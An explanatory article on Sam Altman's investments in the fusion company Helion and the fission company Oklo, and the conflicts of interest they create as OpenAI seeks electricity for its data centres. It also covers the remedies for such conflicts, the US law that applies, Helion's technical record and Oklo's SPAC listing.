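# Sam Altman's stakes in Helion and Oklo and OpenAI's search for power supply

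## OpenAI's need for electricity and the rules on a chief executive's outside investments

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the company that makes ChatGPT. He is also a major investor in two companies that hope to sell electricity. Helion works on fusion, which releases energy by joining light atomic nuclei, and no company has yet sold electricity made that way. Oklo designs reactors that use fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei, as existing nuclear plants do. Altman owns about a third of Helion, holds shares in Oklo, and chaired both companies for about a decade.

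OpenAI needs more electricity than almost any other company. Altman has a conflict of interest whenever OpenAI considers buying power from Helion or Oklo, or investing in them, because he decides or advises for OpenAI and could gain personally from the decision. How much this conflict matters depends partly on how badly OpenAI needs power and who else could supply it.

### How much power OpenAI needs

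AI models run on specialised chips, packed by the hundred thousand into data centres. Because these chips earn no revenue without electricity, the industry measures data centres by the power they draw, in megawatts and gigawatts. One gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts, about the output of one large nuclear reactor. A data centre that draws a gigawatt all year uses 8.76 terawatt-hours, roughly as much as 800,000 American homes.

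Companies quote a data center's power as either "IT power", which covers the chips and servers, or "facility power", which adds cooling, lighting and everything else. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts IT power at OpenAI's biggest working site, in Abilene, Texas, at 824 megawatts. Epoch AI puts the finished site's facility power at about 1.2 gigawatts. The 824 megawatts run chips equivalent to about a million Nvidia H100 processors, at a capital cost of about $31 billion.

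OpenAI's finance chief, Friar, thinks computing capacity determines the company's revenue. Her paper *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026) put capacity at 0.2 gigawatts in 2023, 0.6 in 2024 and about 1.9 in 2025, while annualised revenue rose from $2 billion to $6 billion to more than $20 billion. She argued that more capacity would have brought more paying customers sooner. OpenAI acts on her view, although the figures don't establish that capacity drives revenue, since both roughly tripled each year and a company with fast-growing sales also buys more computers.

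In January 2025 OpenAI announced Stargate, a $500 billion building programme with the cloud company Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank, and set a goal of securing 10 gigawatts in the United States by 2029. OpenAI's *Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age* (2026) announced in April that the company had already passed the goal, adding more than 3 gigawatts in 90 days. Little of that capacity appeared to be running yet. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) estimated the same month that Abilene, the only US Stargate site then running, drew about 0.3 gigawatts.

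The commitments have kept growing. OpenAI is targeting 30 gigawatts of AI computing capacity worldwide by 2030, according to Converge Digest's *OpenAI targets 30GW AI compute buildout by 2030*. In July 2026 it was planning a 3.2-gigawatt campus in Georgia, Collins (2026) reported in *OpenAI is spending $30 billion*. In August it signed a 20-year lease in Pike County, Ohio, for what OpenAI (2026) described as about 8 gigawatts of IT power. By November it was adding another 457 megawatts through a smaller cloud company, Dina (2026) reported in *TensorWave OpenAI deal*. Nvidia's chief executive said in August that OpenAI had committed to about 12 gigawatts of Nvidia systems by 2030, existing and planned, with room to reach 16, according to 每经网's *英伟达：OpenAI承诺2030年前部署约12吉瓦英伟达AI算力* (2026). Nvidia's figure counts chips rather than sites, and the Ohio campus will hold only Nvidia chips, so adding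 these figures together would count some gigawatts twice.

Money and chips limit OpenAI's expansion, but so does the time it takes to secure power. Broadcom, which is helping OpenAI make its own processor, has said that land, electricity and building shells will determine when new capacity arrives, according to 鲍 and 张 in *报道：OpenAI预计2030年算力支出7500亿美元*. A new campus may wait years for a grid connection, and even a modest extension requires major electrical work. In early 2026, OpenAI gave up a planned expansion at Abilene of 600 megawatts, the size of a large power plant. Argus Media reported that the expansion would have required either new substations and large transformers or a substantial power plant on the site.

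### What powers the sites now

Power for OpenAI's American Stargate sites comes mostly from gas and the ordinary grid. The table lists the seven sites as Epoch AI described them in April 2026, before the Georgia and Ohio campuses were added. Capacities are facility power.

| Site | Planned capacity | Source of power |
|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 GW | On-site gas and the Texas grid, including local wind |
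| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 GW | On-site gas |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 GW | On-site gas |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 GW | Mostly new generation and storage built by SB Energy, a SoftBank company |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 GW | 70% solar, wind and battery storage |
| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 GW | The utility DTE Energy, with a battery system |
| Lordstown, Ohio | Under 0.3 GW | Probably the grid |

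On-site gas alone would supply 4.2 of these roughly 9.6 gigawatts, and it helps power Abilene as well. Developers choose it to avoid the queue for a grid connection. *What is So Hard About Behind-The-Meter Power For Datacenters* (Holbrook, Boswall and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026) calls on-site gas AI companies' main answer to power shortages and counts 75 gigawatts of binding orders in its supply chain. OpenAI has said that it builds Stargate campuses around dedicated generation and storage, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI Says Stargate Data Centers Won’t Raise Local Power Bills*. That description fits Texas better than Michigan, where the local utility will supply all the power.

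At Abilene, the developer has installed gas turbines with an initial capacity of 360 megawatts, according to Cleanview, but says the site draws mainly on the Texas grid. Oracle said in September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 megawatts of capacity. Epoch AI estimates that the last two were running by November, but it infers this from how quickly the earlier ones were built.

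The New Mexico campus may be delayed by a year or two because of problems getting gas to its fuel cells, according to ServerNews' *Четыре плана «Б» и все провальные* (2026). Oracle has since promised 2 gigawatts of renewable energy for the state, but the campus will still run on gas, according to Darth Sahara's *Oracle пообещала 2 ГВт возобновляемой энергии для Нью-Мексико* (2026).

The first 800 megawatts at the Ohio campus, due in 2028, will rely largely on the utility AEP's existing network. After that, OpenAI says, the campus will need new power plants. The Department of Energy expects up to 10 gigawatts of new generation there, including 9.2 gigawatts from gas, according to CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants*. SB Energy plans to spend $33 billion on a power plant and $4.2 billion on transmission lines, according to Deutscher (2026), *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt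 AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*. To make itself an easier customer for utilities, OpenAI also plans for future campuses to cut their demand when the grid is under strain, according to its *Introducing the Grid Protectors Program* (November 2026).

None of the seven sites in the table has its own reactor. Some of the electricity OpenAI uses comes from fission, because old nuclear plants feed American grids, but fusion and new fission reactors supply none of these sites so far. OpenAI can get through the next few years without Altman's energy companies, so it does not have to deal with them. The conflict of interest remains, however, because a company with no working product gains a great deal from signing a famous customer, even years before it delivers any power.

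### Altman's pay and holdings

Unlike most founders who run very valuable companies, Altman does not owe his wealth to a stake in his company. He held no direct equity in OpenAI, and his salary was $66,000 in 2024, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (2026), which summarises a Wall Street Journal investigation. The arrangement dates from OpenAI's origins as a nonprofit. Testifying in May 2026 in a lawsuit that his co-founder Elon Musk had brought against OpenAI, Altman confirmed one indirect interest in the company, through Y Combinator, the startup incubator he used to run, as Bloomberg's *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk* (2026) reported.

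In an interview that Vanity Fair published in October 2026, Altman again said that he had no direct equity, and he called the Y Combinator interest a "tiny, tiny sliver of exposure". Dina (2026), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price*, adds that he now wishes he had taken the stock.

Altman's wealth is mostly outside OpenAI. He has stakes in hundreds of startups, a portfolio that Business Today compares in scale to a large venture capital firm, and some of those startups later signed deals with OpenAI. He has also pledged startup shares as security for a line of credit at JPMorgan, which he has used to make further investments. Because a higher valuation supports more borrowing, he has a reason to care about the shares' value long before he sells any.

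### Remedies, from mild to strict

The mildest remedy is disclosure. The executive tells the board what he owns so that the directors know whose advice to discount, but he keeps his financial interest and his influence.

Recusal means staying out of a decision because of a personal interest in it. How far it limits a chief executive's influence depends on how much of the process it covers. He can abstain from the vote after proposing the deal, choosing the negotiators and promoting the technology. A stricter recusal would keep him out of those steps too, but the staff who assess the deal would still work for him and know that he owns the shares.

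If he sits on the supplier's board, he can leave it. A director owes loyalty to the company he directs, so a person on both sides of a sale has two duties that pull against each other, and resigning ends one of them. It also ends his access to the supplier's confidential plans. It doesn't touch his money. (Seats and shares do come apart: Business Today reports that Altman sits on the board of Merge Labs, a brain-implant startup that OpenAI has backed, but owns none of it.)

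Divestment, selling or giving up the holding, removes the executive's financial interest, provided that he doesn't sell to a relative or keep a right to buy it back. But shares in a private company may have few buyers, and a sale just after a favourable deal lets the executive keep the gain. A blind trust, in which a manager trades without telling the owner, helps little when the owner already knows that the trust holds a third of one private company.

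The strictest rule is an outright ban, under which the company either forbids its chief executive to hold such stakes or refuses to do business with any firm in which he holds one. Refusing to do business sometimes deprives the company of the best supplier, and with hundreds of startups in his portfolio, that will happen sooner or later. He could also still gain when OpenAI's general enthusiasm for an industry raises the value of every firm in it.

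### What American law requires

Three sets of rules bear on OpenAI because a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, controls a Delaware for-profit company, OpenAI Group PBC, which is preparing to sell shares to the public. None of them imposes a general ban on related-party transactions, which are deals between a company and a person or firm connected to its directors, officers or large owners.

The main federal rule for charities is section 4958 of the Internal Revenue Code, which taxes an "excess benefit", the amount by which an insider gets more from the charity than he gives in return. The insider owes 25% of the excess, and 200% if he fails to undo the deal in time. Under Treasury regulations, a price is presumed fair if people without a conflict approved it in advance, relied on data about comparable deals and recorded their reasons at the time. A company also counts as an insider when insiders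 and their families hold more than 35% of its votes. A stake of about a third falls just short of that, if votes follow ownership.

It is also unclear how much of OpenAI's business section 4958 covers. The regulations treat a subsidiary's transactions as the charity's own when the charity owns more than half of the subsidiary's stock, by vote or by value. The foundation held about a quarter of the company's shares after the October 2025 restructuring, though it kept the power to appoint the company's directors.

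Under section 144 of Delaware's General Corporation Law, which the legislature rewrote in March 2025, a deal in which an officer has an interest is safe from challenge on that ground if it passes any one of three tests. Disinterested directors can approve it in good faith, knowing the material facts. Disinterested shareholders can approve it in an informed and uncoerced vote. Or the deal can be fair to the company and its shareholders. The statute doesn't require the officer to recuse himself from the deal, but directors who approve it must know about any part he played in initiating or negotiating it.

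A stock market listing adds public disclosure requirements. Item 404 of Regulation S-K, a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) rule, requires a company to disclose every transaction above $120,000 in which a director, an executive, a large shareholder or a close relative of one has a material interest. A company selling shares to the public for the first time must disclose such transactions from the previous three financial years. The company must also describe its policy for reviewing these transactions and identify any that were not reviewed. The exchanges require the audit committee, the group of directors that checks the accounts, or another independent body of the board to oversee such deals on a continuing basis. The New York Stock Exchange requires the review to take place before the deal and the reviewers to prohibit any transaction that goes against shareholders' interests.

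Item 404 doesn't treat an executive's interest in another company as material if his only link to it is a board seat, a stake below 10% (counting his family's shares), or both. Altman's third of Helion is far above that limit. Many small startup stakes in a portfolio like his would fall below it, and OpenAI could sign contracts with those companies without listing the contracts.

In the first half of 2026, OpenAI filed confidentially for a listing, according to Chang (2026) in *OpenAI IPO filing exposes US$665bn spending web and Altman conflict risks*. A confidential filing lets the SEC's staff comment in private, but the company must publish it at least 15 days before marketing the shares to investors. Altman has ruled out a listing in 2026, so outsiders probably won't see the list of related-party deals before 2027.

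### Why boards pay in stock

Listed companies usually pay their chief executives largely in company shares, earned over several years, and restrict their large outside investments. The two practices complement each other. Suppose a company overpays a supplier by $100 million, and its chief executive owns a third of the supplier. He gains about $33 million from that stake. He loses $1 million of that gain if he also owns 1% of the company he runs, and nothing if he owns no shares in it.

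So stock pay alone wouldn't resolve a conflict of this size. Altman would be indifferent to the overpayment only if he owned the same fraction of both companies, and OpenAI is not going to give him a third of its stock. Stock does align an executive with shareholders on the thousands of decisions in which he has no outside interest. When he has a large outside interest, a board needs to limit that stake or keep him well away from the decision.

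One argument for Altman's arrangement is that a chief executive without shares has less reason to chase OpenAI's valuation at the expense of the nonprofit's mission, which is roughly why he was given none. That argument is strongest when the executive's own money is unaffected by the company's decisions, but Altman has invested in startups, some of which do business with OpenAI. He told Vanity Fair that going without equity had turned out to destroy trust, because most people don't think about the world that way.

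## Helion: the investment, the chairmanship and the agreements with OpenAI

Helion is by far the largest of Altman's known holdings in companies that do business with OpenAI. In May 2026 Musk's lawyer showed the court a list of nine such holdings, with their values at the end of 2025. Altman's stake in Helion was worth about $1.7 billion, and the next largest, in the financial software company Stripe, was worth $633 million, according to Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026).

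### How Altman came to own a third of Helion

David Kirtley, who still runs Helion, founded it with three colleagues in 2013. Altman testified that he was friends with the founders and first invested in 2015, but Business Today, summarising the Wall Street Journal, dates his shareholding to 2014. According to GeekWire, he recruited the company into Y Combinator and became Helion's chairman shortly afterwards, in 2015.

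Altman's biggest known investment came in 2021, when he led a $500 million funding round for Helion and supplied $375 million of it. He also joined a $425 million round in January 2025, alongside other existing investors and new ones that included a SoftBank fund (Helion, 2025).

Outsiders didn't learn the size of Altman's stake until the trial. Under cross-examination, he confirmed that he owned roughly a third of Helion, and financial disclosures in the case valued his stake at about $1.65 billion in late 2025. The January 2025 round had valued the company at $5.425 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI is in talks to buy fusion energy from Helion*. If the disclosures used that price, he owned about 30.4%, slightly less than a third.

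He isn't the only OpenAI executive with money in the company. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, is also a backer, as Mathur reported for Reuters.

### What OpenAI discussed and what it signed

Altman raised the idea of a deal himself. He testified that he asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion and vouched for it as a good deal. OpenAI was still a small user of electricity at the time.

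A proposal for a large supply agreement reached the board while Shivon Zilis, a former adviser to Musk, was a director (2020 to 2023). She testified that the directors knew about Altman's and Brockman's interests and that neither man voted, though she thought the deal was odd for OpenAI (Local News Matters, 2026). This was probably the proposal Altman had raised in late 2022, since the dates fit. It is less clear whether it led directly to the agreement OpenAI later signed.

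In June 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI was negotiating to buy large amounts of electricity from Helion. The two companies signed their first agreement that year. Altman told the court that it gave OpenAI an opportunity to buy power later, and that he had recused himself at both companies and had not signed it. 新智元's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a hostile Chinese article that draws on the Journal's reporting, calls the agreement non-binding, which fits Altman's description.

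On 23 March 2026, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that OpenAI was in advanced talks to secure a guaranteed share of Helion's production, initially 12.5%. The talks centred on 5 gigawatts by 2030 and 50 gigawatts by 2035. Axios had all this from one unnamed source, who added that many conditions remained unmet. The companies had not yet chosen a site.

Helion told GeekWire that Altman was leaving its board after more than a decade, and Kirtley said Altman's departure would enable the two companies to work together. But Helion wouldn't confirm the talks, and said it had announced no customers beyond Microsoft and the steelmaker Nucor, for which it plans a 500-megawatt plant in the 2030s. Altman kept his shares and said he would therefore "still be recused from negotiations", as Business Today (2026) reported, but that leaving the board would make governance easier for both companies.

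OpenAI and Helion reached a second agreement that month. Altman testified in May that he was aware of it but not familiar with its details. Its main term, according to Business Today, gives OpenAI the right to buy up to 50 gigawatts from Helion by 2035. A right to buy is weaker than Microsoft's power purchase agreement with Helion. If OpenAI has no obligation to buy, it can take the electricity if Helion ever produces any at a good price, and otherwise buy nothing. It is unclear whether the signed agreement kept the guaranteed 12.5% share.

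Altman testified in May 2026 that OpenAI had never bought or received power from Helion. Helion can't have delivered any since, because its first power plant is still under construction.

### How many reactors the figures imply

Press reports of the March talks differed by a factor of eight on how many reactors Helion would have to build by 2030. Helion expects each reactor to generate about 50 megawatts. The Next Web divided OpenAI's 5 gigawatts by that figure and got 100 reactors. BusinessGhana's *Helion in talks with OpenAi*, a repost of a TechCrunch article, calculated from Helion's total output instead. If OpenAI's 5 gigawatts is 12.5% of that output, the total is 40 gigawatts, or 800 reactors. The same calculation for 2035 adds another 7,200.

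| | By 2030 | By 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's power | 5 GW | 50 GW |
| Reactors for OpenAI alone | 100 | 1,000 |
| Helion's total output if OpenAI's share is 12.5% | 40 GW | 400 GW |
| Reactors in total | 800 | 8,000 |

The total for 2035 is the least certain number here, because Axios gave 12.5% only as OpenAI's initial share. If OpenAI took half of Helion's output by then, Helion would need only 2,000 reactors. It might also build larger reactors, and so need fewer. At the full 400 gigawatts, Helion would generate roughly four-fifths as much electricity as the United States now uses.

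Even the lowest count looks out of reach for 2030. Helion now expects its first plant, a 50-megawatt site called Orion in Malaga, Washington, to reach full power by the end of that year, according to Heatmap News' *What the CEO of America’s Second-Richest Fusion Company Wants* (2026). Orion's capacity is 1% of what OpenAI was discussing for 2030, and Microsoft has already agreed to buy its power. To supply OpenAI on time, Helion would have to build a hundred more reactors before running the first at full power. It would then have to finish one roughly every two days to go from 100 to 1,000 over the following five years.

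To prepare for mass production, Helion is building a factory for capacitors, which store electricity and release it in a burst. Orion needs about 2,500 capacitor units, and Helion's production director told GeekWire that the factory could supply them while running at half its capacity or less. But a hundred reactors of the same design would need 250,000 units, and 800 would need 2 million. The figures in the March talks are more plausible as an upper limit on what OpenAI may buy than as a forecast of what Helion will build.

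### Helion's technical record

Helion plans to draw electricity directly from its fusion machine, while most fusion companies plan to use the heat of the reaction to make steam and turn a turbine. Helion's machine works in pulses. Capacitors send a surge of current through magnets, which squeeze a plasma (a gas so hot that electrons have separated from its atoms) until some of the nuclei fuse. The plasma then expands and pushes back against the magnetic field, which drives a current in the surrounding coils. The machine captures that current and uses part of it for the next pulse.

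This design depends heavily on how much energy the machine recovers. If each pulse takes 100 units of electricity and the machine recovers 95, fusion has to contribute more than 5 units of electricity before Helion has any to sell. If the machine recovers only 80, fusion has to contribute more than 20. Helion can therefore manage with a weaker fusion reaction than its rivals, provided that its losses are very small.

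Helion designed Polaris, its seventh prototype, to show that fusion could generate net electricity, meaning more electricity than the machine consumes, according to Power Magazine. When Helion raised the $500 million in 2021, it said that Polaris could do so as soon as 2024. It missed that date and has since reduced the goal to "demonstrating electricity from fusion", Neuhauser (2026) reported in *Helion quietly shifts goalpost on fusion energy*. Polaris can meet the new goal by converting some fusion energy into electricity, even if it uses far more than it makes. Helion says it changed the goal because the industry had never defined net electricity well and the term caused confusion. Neuhauser points out that the term is in common use and has a specific meaning.

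According to Helion (2026), Polaris was also the first privately funded machine to run on deuterium and tritium, two heavy forms of hydrogen, and has heated plasma to more than 150 million degrees Celsius, up from the company's previous record of 100 million. These are real advances, but deuterium and tritium are the easiest fuels to fuse, and Helion plans to use deuterium and helium-3 in its power plants. Plasma temperature also isn't a measure of how much electricity the machine recovers from each pulse.

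In a May 2023 contract with Microsoft, Helion promised to start supplying power by 2028 and to provide at least 50 megawatts within a year, or pay a financial penalty (Fortune, 2023). As recently as the summer of 2025, Helion said it would begin supplying Microsoft in 2028. During 2026, it removed from its website the prediction that Orion would produce electricity by 2028. On the site, Helion now promises only "initial operations" in 2028, without defining the term.

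Jackie Siebens, a Helion executive, said at a fusion conference that summer that "in no universe" would Orion reach its full 50 megawatts in 2028. She said the contract requires the plant at least to connect to the grid and start operating by the end of 2028. Helion could meet that requirement and still owe Microsoft money. If the terms Fortune described still apply, a plant that starts at the end of 2028 has until the end of 2029 to reach 50 megawatts, a year earlier than Helion now expects to reach it.

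Delays are common in fusion, and most of Helion's rivals never aimed for a date before the 2030s. A more serious worry is that Helion's method may not work at all. In a 2026 paper, the French plasma physicist Timothée Nicolas concluded that a reactor like Polaris probably wouldn't release enough fusion energy to cover its losses. He told Neuhauser that Helion's assumptions seemed wrong "by orders of magnitude", though he also said he was pessimistic about every fusion company's chances of making electricity.

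Karl Lackner, a German plasma physicist, questioned another assumption, that the ions in Helion's fuel can stay much hotter than the electrons around them. Helion needs this temperature gap because the ions do the fusing, while hot electrons radiate energy away. Lackner found that the gap probably wouldn't last in a power plant. Helion answers that it can complete the fusion and recover the energy before the ions cool, and that its equipment recovers electricity far more efficiently than older estimates assume. Measurements from Polaris could settle much of this argument, but Helion generally publishes less about its research than its competitors do.

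These doubts matter less for OpenAI if it only has a right to buy power from Helion. If Helion fails, OpenAI loses a possible supplier that it wasn't relying on. Investing in Helion's shares would have exposed it to much more risk.

### The $500 million proposal and the 2026 funding round

By early 2026 Helion was short of cash and behind on its promises. Business Today reports that Helion planned to raise about $1 billion and that Altman proposed that OpenAI invest roughly half. The deal would have valued Helion at around $35 billion, more than six times its January 2025 valuation. Altman was formally recused from the decision, but OpenAI employees knew what he wanted. Some who reviewed the proposal doubted that the technology would work. Some also avoided an internal channel set up to discuss the proposal because they feared their messages would become evidence in a lawsuit.

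OpenAI declined to invest in Helion but agreed to a contract giving it the right to buy power from the company. Helion has cited the contract in talks with prospective investors. Altman owns a stake in Helion, so he benefits if the contract leads them to pay more for its shares.

Altman had also asked SoftBank to invest in Helion while SoftBank was finalising a $40 billion investment in OpenAI. Masayoshi Son, SoftBank's chief executive, handled the Helion deal personally, which surprised some of his staff. SoftBank's Vision Fund 2 was among the new investors in the January 2025 round. SoftBank may have invested because it liked Helion, as other new investors joined the same round, but it also had an obvious reason to keep Altman happy while negotiating its stake in OpenAI. OpenAI's board had no vote on SoftBank's investment in Helion.

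After OpenAI's refusal, Helion cut its target to $250 million at a valuation of $15 billion. In June 2026 it announced that it had raised $465 million at a valuation of $15.5 billion, including the new money. Thrive Capital led the round. It is an investor in OpenAI, and Business Today describes it as closely associated with Altman. SoftBank's fund invested again. Helion's list of investors in the round doesn't include Altman. In September Helion added $35 million, bringing the round to $500 million, as Stiffler (2026) reported in *Helion funding round grows to $500M amid uncertainty*.

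Thrive's ties to Altman and OpenAI are a reason to treat the new valuation with some caution, but it is still informative because investors such as Lux Capital, Peak XV Partners and Ford's executive chairman, Bill Ford, also joined the round. The June price suggests that OpenAI was right to refuse. Its $500 million would have bought about 1.4% of Helion at a $35 billion valuation, compared with about 3.2% at the valuation Thrive accepted.

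### What the stake is worth

The table gives estimates of Altman's stake at each of the three valuations, assuming that he owned 30.4% of Helion at the end of 2025 and has neither bought nor sold shares since. Issuing new shares reduces existing shareholders' percentages, which investors call dilution, so the estimates for the two later valuations allow for the shares that Helion sold, or would have sold, at those valuations.

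| Valuation of Helion | Altman's share | Value of his stake |
|---|---|---|
| $5.4 billion (January 2025) | 30.4% | $1.65 billion |
| $15.5 billion (June 2026) | 29.5% | $4.6 billion |
| $35 billion (proposed, with $1 billion of new money) | 29.5% | $10.3 billion |

新智元 values Altman's stake at $4.1 billion or more after the June round, which would be about 26% of the company. This is somewhat below the estimate here, perhaps because Helion has issued other shares, for example to employees, or because the figure is a cautious minimum. Both figures are paper values. New investors in startups often get better terms than earlier ones, so older shares may be worth less than the latest price implies, and Altman would struggle to sell a holding this large at that price.

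Altman's stake is likely to be diluted further. Stiffler (2026) reported in *Fusion startup Helion lines up potential $175M CHIPS award* that in October 2026 Helion lined up a potential federal award of up to $175 million to develop chips that can handle the large electrical pulses in its machines. The US government would get a minority stake under the proposal, according to EconoTimes' *Helion Seeks Up to $175 Million in Federal Chip Funding* (2026). If it received shares worth the full award at June's price, it would own about 1% of Helion, so Altman's percentage would barely change.

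Helion's valuation matters far more to Altman than the dilution of his stake. The June round added about $2.9 billion to the stake's value, although Helion had not yet shown that it could produce net electricity. If OpenAI and others had invested at a $35 billion valuation, the gain would have been about $8.7 billion, more than 17 times the amount he wanted OpenAI to invest.

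## Oklo: the stock market listing and Altman's exit as chairman

Oklo carries less scientific risk than Helion, because fission plants have sold electricity since the 1950s. Oklo still has to show that it can license, fuel and build its reactors at a price customers will pay. Unlike Helion, it is publicly listed, so its SEC filings publicly record Altman's roles there, though they contain little about his shares.

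### The Aurora reactor and its licences

Jacob DeWitte and Caroline Cochran (now Caroline DeWitte), a married couple, founded Oklo in 2013. Their reactor, Aurora, is a fast reactor cooled by liquid metal. Most existing reactors use water to carry away heat and to slow the neutrons that split uranium atoms. A fast reactor does not slow the neutrons, so it can extract more energy from uranium and turn unused uranium into new fuel, according to *Sam Altman Steps Down As Chair Of Nuclear Startup Oklo* (Dalton, 2025). Oklo plans to own and run the plants and sell the power under long-term contracts.

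In July 2023 Oklo planned to build an Aurora reactor of up to 15 megawatts for less than $60 million, S&P Global reported. By April 2025 the planned output was 75 megawatts, which Oklo had recently raised from 50 to meet demand from AI data centres, according to Data Center Dynamics. The 2023 cost estimate is therefore of little use for the current design.

A commercial power reactor in the United States normally needs a licence from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). The NRC denied Oklo's first application in 2022 because it lacked enough information on several key topics, and Oklo began preparing a second attempt in March 2025. It has since made more progress with the Department of Energy, which can authorise some reactors itself. In June 2026 the department approved a preliminary safety analysis for the first Aurora, at Idaho National Laboratory, according to World Nuclear News'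 *DOE approval milestone for Oklo reactor* (2026). In a November announcement summarising its achievements, Oklo (2026) listed a site permit, a fuel award and a licence application, but no NRC licence.

Oklo does have one reactor running. Its Groves test reactor in Texas reached criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, in August 2026, less than a year after groundbreaking. The Department of Energy cleared it for unrestricted operations in November, according to World Nuclear News' *US test reactor cleared for operations* (2026). Groves is for isotope work, testing and training rather than for selling electricity, but it is good evidence that Oklo can finish a reactor quickly. (Chris Wright, who became energy secretary in February 2025, left Oklo's board to take the job. That is a separate potential conflict from Altman's.)

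In April 2025 Data Center Dynamics reported that Oklo was targeting 2027 for the first Aurora, while Dalton reported only that Oklo aimed to deploy it before the end of the decade. The 2027 date now looks unlikely. *In a First for Advanced Nuclear* (Patel, 2026) reported that Siemens Energy was still building the plant's steam turbine and generator in Germany in June 2026, and a preliminary safety analysis isn't permission to operate. The plant could plausibly produce power before 2030, but that would still be too late for most of the Stargate sites OpenAI is building now.

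### How AltC took Oklo public

Altman's connection to Oklo began when he was running Y Combinator, which made an early investment of about $120,000 in the company, according to SPACInsider (2023). He became Oklo's chairman in 2015.

In 2021 Altman and Michael Klein, a former Citigroup banker, set up AltC Acquisition Corp., with Altman as chief executive. AltC was a special purpose acquisition company (SPAC), a listed shell that raises money and then takes a private firm public by merging with it. Altman's biography in AltC's prospectus, which SPACInsider reproduced, disclosed that he ran OpenAI and chaired both Helion and Oklo. Investors could therefore see from the start that he had an interest in two possible merger partners.

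AltC, which Altman ran, agreed on 11 July 2023 to merge with Oklo, which he chaired. The deal valued Oklo at $850 million before the new money. Altman's two roles conflicted, because Oklo's owners wanted a high valuation and AltC's public shareholders wanted a low one. If AltC brought in $306 million in cash, roughly what it eventually did, Oklo's existing owners would keep about 74% of the combined company at a valuation of $850 million, but only about 66% at $600 million, ignoring the sponsor's shares.

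The announcement put the price at about half that of comparable clean energy listings, but the companies making the deal chose the comparison. Altman had a second reason to want a merger. The sponsors of a SPAC, the people who set it up, normally receive a large block of shares for very little money. Those shares become worthless if the SPAC fails to complete a merger in time, so a mediocre deal is much better for the sponsors than no deal. AltC's sponsor later distributed its Oklo shares to its members, including Klein's firm, according to a filing by M. Klein Associates. As AltC's co-founder, Altman probably had an interest in those shares.

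DCVC's *Oklo, an Advanced Fission Technology Company, to Go Public*, a copy of the merger announcement, identified Altman as both Oklo's chairman and AltC's chief executive. AltC's public shareholders had some protection. On 26 April 2024, AltC filed a proxy statement setting out the deal for shareholders, who then voted on it. As shareholders in a SPAC, they could also ask for their money back before the merger closed. Almost none did by the deadline, so Oklo received more than $306 million, nearly all the cash in AltC's trust, Nuclear Engineering International reported. The merger closed on 9 May 2024.

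The lack of withdrawals shows that shareholders liked the deal, but it is weaker evidence that $850 million was a fair price, because shareholders have no reason to take the refund while the shares trade above it. Altman's fame helped support the shares. About 5 million AltC shares changed hands before noon on the day the deal was announced, among the busiest debuts of any SPAC deal that year. SPACInsider attributed the interest to the names involved, above all Altman's, because of his work at OpenAI. OpenAI's success was helping Oklo raise money before the two companies had any business together. Altman encouraged the association, calling "abundant intelligence and abundant energy" the two most important inputs to a great future.

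AltC shareholders who kept their shares did very well. SPAC shares usually start at $10, and Oklo's valuations of its executives' unvested stock imply a share price of $21.23 at the end of 2024 and $71.76 a year later. Much of the rise came from investors' enthusiasm for companies that might supply power for AI.

### How much of Oklo Altman owns

Altman kept the chairmanship after the merger and waived his pay as a director, so his financial interest in Oklo came from his shares. How many he held is hard to establish. Oklo's *Definitive Proxy Statement* (2025) lists the directors' holdings as of 7 April 2025, when he was still chairman, but omits his because he resigned on 22 April, the day Oklo filed it.

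Oklo's *Proxy Statement* (2026) gives no figure for him either, but it names every shareholder known to own more than 5% of the company, and the only one besides the founders is the asset manager BlackRock. Altman therefore probably owned fewer than 8.7 million of the 173.9 million shares in April 2026. At the share price at the end of 2025, 8.7 million shares would have been worth about $620 million, but his stake could be far smaller. As a former director with a stake below 5%, he generally doesn't have to report his trades, so he could also have sold shares since leaving without the public knowing.

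Altman's conflict of interest is thus much smaller at Oklo than at Helion. If OpenAI overpaid Oklo by $100 million, his share of the gain would be less than $5 million, compared with about $33 million at Helion. The larger temptation is a contract's effect on Oklo's share price. If news of an OpenAI contract lifted the shares by 20%, a stake at the upper limit would gain about $125 million, and he could sell it the same week. Because Oklo is publicly traded, he could also divest from it far more easily than from Helion.

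OpenAI's listing may not reveal much about this, because a stake this small probably falls under the SEC's 10% exemption. Even while Altman was chairman, OpenAI could have left an Oklo contract off its list if his stake was below 10% at the time.

### The exit of April 2025

Altman resigned as Oklo's chairman and as a director on 22 April 2025, with immediate effect, and DeWitte replaced him as chairman. Oklo said in its *Form 8-K* (2025), the notice that companies file with the SEC after important events, that Altman's decision was not due to any disagreement over the company's "operations, policies or practices". It gave no reason for the resignation and did not mention OpenAI or a conflict of interest.

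Altman said publicly that Oklo was exploring partnerships to supply clean energy, particularly for AI, and that he believed "now is the right time for me to step down". DeWitte praised him as "instrumental in shaping Oklo's trajectory", according to Nuclear Engineering International. Cochran said Oklo would continue to explore partnerships with leading AI companies, "including potentially with OpenAI".

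Dalton wrote that Altman was leaving to avoid a conflict of interest ahead of talks between OpenAI and Oklo on an energy supply agreement. *Sam Altman steps down as Oklo board chair*, a CNBC report published by NBC Miami, said more cautiously that the move gave Oklo more flexibility to work with OpenAI or other hyperscalers, the companies that run the largest data centres. Dalton is very likely right about the motive, since Altman and Cochran came close to giving it themselves. But their statements don't establish that the two companies had scheduled any talks, because "potentially" could describe either a negotiation about to start or only a hope.

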